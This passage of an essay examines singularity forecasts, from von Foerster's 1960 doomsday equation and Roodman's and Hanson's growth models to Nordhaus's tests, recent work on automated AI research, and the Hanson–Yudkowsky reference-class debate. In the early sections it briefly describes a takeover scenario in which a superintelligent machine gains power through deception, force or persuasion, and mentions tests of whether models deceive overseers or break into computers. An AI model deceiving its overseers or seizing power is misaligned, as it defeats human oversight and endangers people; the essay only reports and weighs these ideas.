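This evidence supports only part of what Moravec and Kurzweil promised. Language models did not come from scanning brains, so their success is little evidence that anyone will be able to copy a human mind, and even less that the copy would be the same person. Nobody has brought back the dead, and the matter of the universe has not become any more intelligent since 2005. Recent progress gives the least support to the parts of the story that most resemble Christian salvation. So Geraci's comparison still fits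 the hope of digital immortality, but it now poorly describes the expectation that machines will outthink people.

Skeptics can point to the same systems. People use them to draft emails and fix spreadsheets, but so far they still have to pay rent, and they still age. Altman's announcement in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, with no decisive moment to mark it, would sound familiar to a historian of religion. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the prophecy had been fulfilled in heaven, where nobody could see it. Altman can at least point to machines that people can see. But if the singularity can arrive without ending ordinary life, it is no longer clear what evidence would show that it had not arrived.

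Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the old dream in today's promises that technology will repair the world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from it. Thelot applies the same analysis to people who expect somebody to build a machine smarter than any human, which will then gain enormous power through deception, force or persuasion and destroy everyone. Thelot calls this imagined superintelligence "quasi-magical".

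Calling belief in the singularity religious is fair when the believer treats intelligence as a power that can do anything, a mistake that Nielsen's examples from physics were meant to prevent. It is less fair to the singularity story as a whole, because researchers can now test several of its steps separately, which nobody could do with the prophecies in the Book of Revelation. They can run experiments on whether a model deceives its overseers, how well it persuades people, and whether it breaks into computers when it has the chance.

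## What happened to the forecasts that put a date on the singularity?

The most precisely dated singularity was due on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity around then if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their forecast did not involve AI, but later writers used the same kind of equation to predict explosive growth in economic output, which some of them expect AI to cause.

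The day passed quietly, and researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many of them laughed at the old forecast, though many people were thinking about AI.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, all of humanity plays as one side in a two-player game against nature. A larger population is then a stronger player, so each person has a better chance of surviving and raising children.

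To put this into an equation, let N be the number of people and suppose that the growth rate per person is a·N^(1/k), which rises with N. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a and k. As the date t approaches t0, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity.

The equation is easiest to follow when k = 1. The growth rate is then proportional to the population, and each doubling takes half the time left before t0. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the one after that 8. All the doublings after 1960 fit into those 67 years, as in Solomonoff's series of ever shorter steps. By contrast, a population that grows by a constant 2% a year doubles every 35 years and never becomes infinite. Growth is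 called hyperbolic when its rate rises with size, so that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. They claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

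The 0.87 in the forecast date falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite number of people. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, used von Foerster's papers to study how far the article was a joke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. In an early draft, humanity would "choke" to death, but he and his co-authors decided that "be squeezed" was better. They also ran the formula backward, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

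But the paper also called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate about in half, to just over two children per family. So the forecast described what would happen if nothing changed.

### Still ahead of schedule

The table compares the population given by the formula with the actual population, in billions. Most of the actual figures are milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) and Son Mühür's *Dünya nüfusu ne kadar oldu?*, a Turkish news article.

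| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |

In late 2026, when the formula reached infinity, there were about 8.3 billion people.

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed to hold up, and if anything to be too cautious. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts it behind the forecast from about 1993, so the crossover must have come at around that time.

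Yet the population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. The total kept up for so long because the real population started above the curve and at first grew faster than the formula required. Between 1974 and 1987, the formula required growth of more than 2% a year, but the population grew by about 1.7% a year. Comparing growth rates would have shown by the 1980s that the forecast was failing, even though the total population was still ahead of it.

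The forecast could still be considered open, because its margin of error runs until 2032. But even for a singularity that year, the same formula gives a 2020 population of about 15 billion, nearly twice the real number.

The original formula would also have needed impossible birth rates. For 2020, it requires growth of 14% a year. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each would have to have a baby at least every two years. By the start of 2025, growth would be over 50% a year, and each would need to have two babies a year. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that biological limits on fertility meant the hyperbola could never have worked as a long-term forecast.

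### Why growth slowed

Ediev and the economic demographer Dean Spears both say that the population grew so fast mainly because fewer children died, not because women had more of them. Death rates cannot keep falling forever, and once most children survived, parents chose to have fewer. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today.

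That is close to the family size von Foerster and colleagues asked for, and Ediev remarks that people seem to have had a built-in "peoplo-stat" all along. Some governments did use force, as in China's one-child policy and India's sterilization campaigns of the 1970s, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it. So the doomsday paper's warning doesn't seem to have prevented the disaster it predicted.

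The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Cohen thinks nobody in 1960 knew the growth rate was about to peak. Spears is harsher, saying there was never any reason to expect such fast growth to continue. They may both be right, because a demographer could have known the acceleration had to end without knowing when.

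### Yakovenko's new curve

The physicist Victor Yakovenko revisited the equation in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using newer data covering 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N. If growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, this gives a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the singularity.

Yakovenko found a nearly straight line only between about 1700 and 2000, and extending it gave an infinite population in 2030. Before 1700, the population followed a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people and Yakovenko's slower curve gives about 190 million. The law was supposed to have held for two thousand years, but it had held for only about three hundred. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

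After 2000, the data bend away from the line. Yakovenko fits the bend with

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is about 263 billion. In 1800 the 32 makes almost no difference, and growth is hyperbolic. Near 2030 it matters a great deal, because the bottom of the fraction can't fall below 32. Instead of going to infinity, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. Yakovenko's explanation is that growth can't keep accelerating once it happens on the scale of a single human life. This seems reasonable for a species that takes about twenty years to raise a child.

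Yakovenko's forecast of what comes next is much less convincing. His curve is symmetrical, so the population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. That is a loss of about 75 million people a year, but only about 60 million now die each year. Even if deaths rose as the world aged, births would almost have to stop. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It estimates the current population at 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

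The economist Javier Birchenall criticized von Foerster for turning a temporary demographic pattern into a timeless law, and this criticism seems to apply to the second curve as well. Birchenall extends the warning to AI forecasts, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

### More people, more ideas

Even if the curve is wrong, the reason von Foerster gave for it may be partly right. The economist Michael Kremer worked out a more exact version in 1993, which goes roughly like this:

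1. Each person has a small chance of coming up with a useful idea, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas.
2. Everyone can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a plow or a field.
3. Better ideas produce more food.
4. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, and living standards hardly rose.

The growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size, which is the doomsday equation with k = 1.

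Kremer also had evidence that didn't come from fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500, the regions ranked in technology by order of size: Europe, Asia and Africa together were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. These are only five cases, and the regions also differed in crops and animals, but the pattern is what the model predicts.

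The fourth step stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this change, together with standard theories of how ideas drive growth, explains both the acceleration over ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries since. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) similarly argues that machines partly made up for slower population growth, but the world no longer turned its wealth into new researchers as quickly as before.

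### Roodman's date

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, shifted the question from population to gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

He illustrates the feedback with a toy economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labor, capital and education doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units of each input, raising each from two to six. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

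Roodman added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as plagues and wars, then ran it 10,000 times from the world's actual output in 2019. In the median run, output reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so doubling output makes growth about 46% faster. This feedback is weaker than von Foerster's, in which doubling the population doubled the growth rate, but it still leads to infinity.

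In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the model's equation is right, and Roodman found signs that it is wrong. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Robin Hanson fits much the same record with a series of separate growth modes instead of one accelerating curve.

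Roodman doesn't think output can become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread, but this doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that if the old pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

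### Turning money into researchers

Alexander suggests that AI could repair the broken step. A rich society doesn't raise more children, but it can buy more computers. If computers can do researchers' work, that spending would again lead to more discoveries, which would make more money. This loop would also run faster than before because programs don't need twenty years of upbringing and education. Yakovenko's limit of a human lifetime would therefore no longer apply.

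People can already buy some research this way, such as the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But the argument holds only if AI does nearly all of the work. If researchers still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster, however quickly machines did the rest.

New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the most plausible models include this difficulty, and that steady growth in them requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate in these models if more output leads to more people. The case that AI will accelerate growth therefore depends on whether artificial researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder, which we can't determine from population data.

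Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support the old dates. Von Foerster got 2026 from how quickly people had turned ideas into more people, and Roodman got 2047 mostly from economies in which people did the inventing. A feedback loop that runs through computers would have its own speed, which nobody can infer from either curve.

### Adams, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Fisher and Severini report that Henry Adams started from coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Yakovenko found that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, so coal output and population are to some extent measures of the same growth. The match between Adams's date and von Foerster's is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

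Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He gave this date only as a probability and did not derive it from a curve, so the miss is evidence against his judgment of the timing and little evidence against the intelligence explosion itself.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. If the singularity has already begun, as Altman announced, Vinge was right, but only in Altman's loose sense of "singularity". Suppose someone in 1993 had given Vinge's range a 90% chance, spread evenly over its 26 years. After 22 years without a singularity, and with no other evidence, they should have lowered this to about 58%. But AI has also improved enormously since 1993, which could easily push the figure back up.

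Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His exponential curve never reaches infinity, so he has to choose the second date by deciding how much computing power would be enough. Both dates are still in the future, but one of his related forecasts has already failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. He now makes another forecast that will be easy to check, which is that from 2029, people who take good care of themselves will gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year they live.

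### What a missed date refutes

By November 2026, population growth had been slowing for half a century, so von Foerster's curve was wrong and a later date would not fix it. If there had been 20 billion people by then, growing by 10% a year, it would be fair to say he had the right curve and was a few years out. The part of his mechanism in which more people lead to more ideas may well still hold, but the step from more wealth to more children failed.

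Good's forecast is harder to learn from because his mechanism, an intelligence explosion, has not been properly tested. The missed date shows only that a machine able to start one is taking longer to build than he expected. Believers can keep postponing the date, as Charles Platt complained.

The missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next forecast of a specific year, especially one taken from a fitted curve. They don't show that the singularity will never happen, because every predicted date that has already passed would be a miss even if the singularity were coming next year.

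Growth rates are a better test than dates, as they were for population in the 1980s. Good's argument implies that AI should improve faster as machines take over more of the work of designing it, unless the remaining problems get harder just as fast. If machines come to do nearly all of that work and progress does not speed up, there will be good reason to doubt the mechanism itself.

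## Does the history of economic growth make a singularity more or less likely?

The acceleration of economic growth over the very long run can be described as a smooth curve, like Roodman's, or as a series of long periods of steady growth, with a switch to a much faster rate after each one. Hanson (2000) took the second approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He called each period a growth mode, during which the economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval, and asked what the past switches implied about the next one.

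### Three speeds in two million years

Hanson based his figures for world output on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had used estimates of ancient population to estimate output in eras without money. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

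The best-fitting hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster used, reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. A sum of four exponential curves missed by only 1.8%, but one of the four, which doubled every 58 years, didn't match any obvious era. Hanson therefore let the modes blend at different speeds. If x is the old mode's contribution and y is the new one's, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

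When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. This version needed only three modes and had an error of 1.7%. For the switch to farming, a was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the switch to industry, it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

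The table combines the two fits. It starts with the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson treated as a possible earlier mode.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | about 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4800 BC | about 900 years | about 250 times |
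| Industry, recent rate | about 1900 | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Industry, fitted long-run rate | about 2020 | about 6 years | about 150 times |

Industry has two rows because, in the blended model, the 15-year doubling time is only a stage in a slow transition that is still going on. Under that model, growth would eventually settle at a doubling every six years.

### How fast, and when?

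If the next switch raises the growth rate by 60 to 250 times, as the last two did, the new doubling time depends on which industrial rate one starts from:

| Starting doubling time | 60 times faster | 250 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | about three months | about three weeks |
| 6 years | about five weeks | about nine days |

The five-week figure combines a six-year doubling time for industry with a 60-fold speedup over farming, but a six-year doubling time implies a 150-fold speedup. When Hanson used the six-year rate throughout, he got a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month, but that range fits the six-year rate better.

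Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings in earlier growth modes. He reasoned that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. Farming might need enough hunters living close together, for example, and industry enough farmers. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven and a half times under farming. Industry had already passed nine doublings by 2000, so if it had followed either pattern, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry does the same, the transition will come in 2072. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

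A jump to much faster growth might come with little warning. Robin Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* describes a hypothetical transition as gradual as the one to industry. In this scenario, the world economy grows 6% in 2040 and barely noticeably faster in 2041, then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

### An upheaval that people can describe

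Hanson's forecast involves what Bostrom calls Verticality, but not what he calls Unpredictability. The economy would change faster than it ever has, but Hanson thought he could say roughly why and what the result would look like.

He looked for the cause by asking what people spend money on. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy and transportation each make up a small part of the economy, so even a large improvement in one of them would add little to the total. Radical nanotechnology would mostly make factories cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. But wages make up about two-thirds of all income, so only something that replaces human labor, or makes it vastly more productive, could speed up the whole economy.

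Hanson thought machines about as capable as people would be enough to cause a singularity, even without an intelligence explosion. Factories can make new machines much faster than parents can raise new workers, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown.

He compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. So far the water has covered a little of the shore at a time, and this has usually made the dry land more valuable. When machines took over most car assembly, for example, car designers earned more. But if the land ahead is a wide plateau, a small rise could flood a huge number of jobs at once.

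If machines took every job, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, while the wealth of anyone who owned land or machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. Interest rates would be very high. Firms would train a few machine workers intensively and copy the best. They would also make more things locally, since the economy might double in the time a ship took to cross the Pacific.

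In 2004 Hanson thought software that could do nearly everything people do might be centuries away, and he expected scanned human brains to come first. Language models have made that order look unlikely. But his argument about wages doesn't depend on how the machines work, and a reader can dispute each step of it. It also implies that the change would spread through the whole economy instead of starting with one machine that outgrows everyone else, a point he and Yudkowsky later debated at length.

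Finney noticed a tension with an earlier paper, in which Hanson had concluded that no single invention was likely to push the world quickly into very fast growth, because the world takes so long to absorb even a technology as useful as the computer. The plateau partly resolves this tension, because ordinary computers left most jobs to people.

### Three points and two transitions

Hanson's growth rate for the hunting mode rests on very little data. Growing from ten thousand people to four million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years if they are spread over two million years. Hanson had only one population estimate between those endpoints, for 750,000 BC. If the population was still ten thousand in 200,000 BC, it then doubled about every 22,000 years, and growth under farming was about 25 times faster than under hunting, not 250 times. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledged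 that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

The forecast also depends on which model one chooses. The sum of four exponentials has the same number of parameters as the blended model and fits almost as well. It includes some much smaller jumps, so it allows a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, which would be extraordinary, but people could probably still follow events as they happened.

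Hanson tested both models using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the blended model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. Output grew 37-fold. This is a fair test of how well the models follow a transition that has already begun, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the transition beforehand.

Counting doublings would have predicted the shift from farming to industry badly. If someone in 1700 had known the figures for hunting and farming, and had expected farming to last as many doublings as hunting did, they would have put the next mode around the year 3200, at 900 years per doubling. In Hanson's model, industry takes over in 2020. The prediction would have been off by little more than one doubling, but that is over a thousand years.

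No one has shown that growth modes follow a law, either. Roodman pointed out that if they did, Hanson's series of modes would also lead to infinity. A mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks would be over in about four months, the next would last a day or two, and the one after that well under an hour. Hanson agreed that such a series can't go on forever, and he expected physical limits to end it within decades. So the pattern has to break at some point, and we can't tell from two transitions whether it will break before the next mode or after it. In the final version of his paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

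Economic growth has sped up enormously at least once, so another acceleration would have a precedent. But the dates and speeds are little more than guesses.

### Garfinkel's challenge

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it and questioned whether the older data show any acceleration at all. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change explains that at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend.

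His main complaint was that much of the data is close to invention. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also argued that Kremer's model overstates how much new ideas contributed to growth before modern times, and that it may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

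An error in one ancient population estimate can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second, so growth sped up. If the population in the year 1 was actually 50% larger, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

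The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are indeed too noisy to use, but he thought that discarding them mostly returns us to our earlier beliefs. He considered continuous acceleration the better starting assumption, because a series of three exponentials has more parameters to adjust and still fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Growth accelerated during those centuries, which also have the best data. Garfinkel's test is also stricter than the forecast requires, since in Roodman's model the growth rate rises much less than in proportion to output, and output still explodes.

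Even if growth has jumped to a faster mode only once, we still have to ask whether it could do so again, as *a note on historical economic growth* observes. Garfinkel concluded only that there is less reason to expect an explosion than people had supposed. His criticism weakens the case for Roodman's and Hanson's dates more than the case that an explosion is possible.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus ignored the distant past and looked for early signs of a singularity in American data. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

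Computers have become cheaper very quickly, but William Nordhaus pointed out that people can't eat what their iPhones produce. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labor, energy and materials, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, firms switch to information so much as it gets cheaper that it takes a growing share of their costs, and growth speeds up. If it is below one, information takes a shrinking share, and the inputs that improve slowly end up limiting growth.

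Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, information capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. For decades nothing dramatic happens, but after about 70 years growth goes off the chart. Wages soar too, although workers receive a tiny share of the total. He then listed what people should see if the real economy were on such a path:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Projected date |
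|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | – |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive | about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Positive | more than 100 years away |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | Negative | – |

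Nordhaus (2021) looked for six signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near. Only two of the signs were positive, and only weakly. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, economic growth passes 20% once that share reaches 80%, which would happen in 2100 if the share kept rising at the same rate. Productivity growth, however, had peaked in the 1950s.

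Projecting a process that is supposed to accelerate with a straight line probably gives dates that are too late, even if his model is right. The model may also be wrong. In it, technology improves at a constant 10% a year, whereas in Good's argument machines make technology improve faster. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson agreed that the data had rejected most of the predictions, but called the model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked for a simple one that fit better.

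Most of these tests would miss Hanson's own scenario, because nothing unusual happens to growth until about five years before the economy is growing sixfold in a year. Nordhaus used airline pilots to illustrate why change might be so abrupt. Going from two pilots per plane to one doubles pilot productivity, and going from one to none makes it infinite.

### Growth in 2026

The world economy isn't accelerating yet. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts. World growth was 3.5% in 2025, and the Fund expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. For the United States, where the leading AI companies are, it expects 2.3% in both years.

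AI already affects these numbers, but mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centers and chips, which can raise output for a few years even if nobody finds a good use for them. That spending has roughly offset the damage from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the IMF thinks growth is shifting between countries more than it is rising or falling overall, and that 32 economies now account for 95% of it.

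These figures count against Hanson's model, which blends the old and new modes and gives them equal weight in 2020. Industry's long-run growth rate is about 11% a year and farming's is less than 0.1%, so the world economy should have been growing by 5% to 6% a year by then, and accelerating. At 3.1% a year, output takes 23 years to double, not 15. Industry has had about ten and a half doublings so far, so at this pace the sixteenth would come around 2150, not in 2072. Christiano noted that recent growth has also been slower than the smooth curve predicts.

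### What economists now disagree about

Recent work on explosive growth relies less on ancient history and more on models of what happens when AI does researchers' work. The main obstacle to such growth is what economists call a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and holds back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes several of these models. In one by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of goods and ideas, but tasks can't easily substitute for one another, so the slowly improving ones limit growth.

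Suppose machines took over the tasks that make up two-thirds of all costs and did them for free, and the displaced workers moved to the remaining third. Output would triple. If that happened over 30 years, it would add almost four percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the present rate. The extra growth would then stop, because people would again be doing all the work that cost anything.

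The answer changes if the remaining third keeps shrinking. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

A runaway feedback loop may start most easily in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains the usual test, which depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. If the software does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above one, because each improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next at the same pace. When r is below one, each improvement adds too little effort to keep up that pace, and progress slows.

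Estimates from past AI progress put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. According to the paper, automation hasn't yet crossed the threshold for this acceleration, but newer systems are probably getting close.

Other constraints may well hinder a singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, computing power for experiments and data as possible bottlenecks. For example, if AI agents lack the taste to choose good research questions, running more of them helps less and less while people with that taste remain scarce.

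Even very capable AI doesn't start the feedback loop on its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes what AI can do from how much computing power it needs. If a model could perform every research task but needed so much computing power that a company could run only ten copies, it would add ten researchers. Making the model more efficient would let the company run more copies, so efficiency plays the part that population growth played in Kremer's account of the past.

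The main question is therefore similar to the one Nordhaus identified, which is whether something that improves quickly can replace the things that don't. We can't yet answer this from growth statistics, because people still do an essential part of nearly every kind of work. Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century. A forecaster who extends today's 3% growth to 2100 assumes that people will still be essential then. The past two centuries are poor evidence for that assumption, because every machine in that period needed people.

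## Which past events are the right comparison for superintelligence?

Historical statistics help forecast superintelligence only if some past events resemble it in the ways that matter. Between 2008 and 2010, contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and to its offshoot LessWrong argued about which events those are. One contributor concluded that a singularity might be overdue, and another that it had practically no chance of happening.

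### Reference class tennis

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, complained that almost everyone who wrote about the singularity took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors build up in a long chain of details. He instead used his growth modes as the reference class, and suggested on that basis that another jump in growth was perhaps already overdue and would be well overdue in a century.

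Hanson also used these cases to forecast who would benefit. The first people to adopt a new growth mode always gained an advantage, but it seemed to shrink each time. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought this was partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore didn't expect "an AI in some basement" to take over the world.

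A LessWrong commenter called taw used the outside view to argue against the singularity, placing it among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and giving such beliefs a success rate of 0%.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, objected to both. If he had to pick a class, he would pick the origin of life and the point when humans began to design things, as only evolution had done before. Anyone who expected things to go on roughly as usual would have been badly wrong both times. But he didn't want to pick one, and he called the exercise "reference class tennis" because each player can answer the other's class with one that suits his own forecast. He expected people to compare the outcome afterward to the invention of farming if the whole economy speeds up, to the origin of life if a single AI races ahead, and to the apocalypse predicted in the Book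 of Daniel if nothing happens.

### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for some problems and asked why. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, which they said was normal for them.

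These forecasts work because there are many past cases, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls. Hanson had only four cases, ranging from the growth of animal brains to the growth of factories. Experiments with shoppers show that people plan their shopping badly, but they are much weaker evidence that four old transitions are a better guide to self-improving AI than thinking about how such an AI would work.

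Yudkowsky had described his alternative in a long debate with Hanson in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). When engineers understand every part of a problem precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. When the problem is new and its causes have changed, Yudkowsky recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the support is very one-sided.

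His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which human engineers produced. He thought progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he wouldn't say by how much or when. This seems hard to dispute at a factor of a million. But computers already did a growing share of chip design in 2008, and the doubling had not become faster, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. So even a causal argument that seems to point only one way can miss an opposing factor. A forecast with no number or date is also hard to prove wrong.

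### Which features of a hammer matter?

Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Every forecaster ignores some details and keeps others, so he thought the debate should be about which details to keep and how well those details have worked in other cases.

He illustrated this with a hammer. Its length and conductivity matter to someone deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, while its color and texture matter to someone hanging it on a wall as decoration. The decorator may group the hammer with a mask, but that grouping wouldn't help someone packing a toolbox. Hanson took his categories from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ideas such as "optimization" that he had mostly developed himself.

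Yudkowsky answered that using the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI settles most of the argument in advance. He also thought people choose the relevant features by picturing causes. Hanson had said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either, and anyone who imagines fitting it into a toolbox can see that shape matters too.

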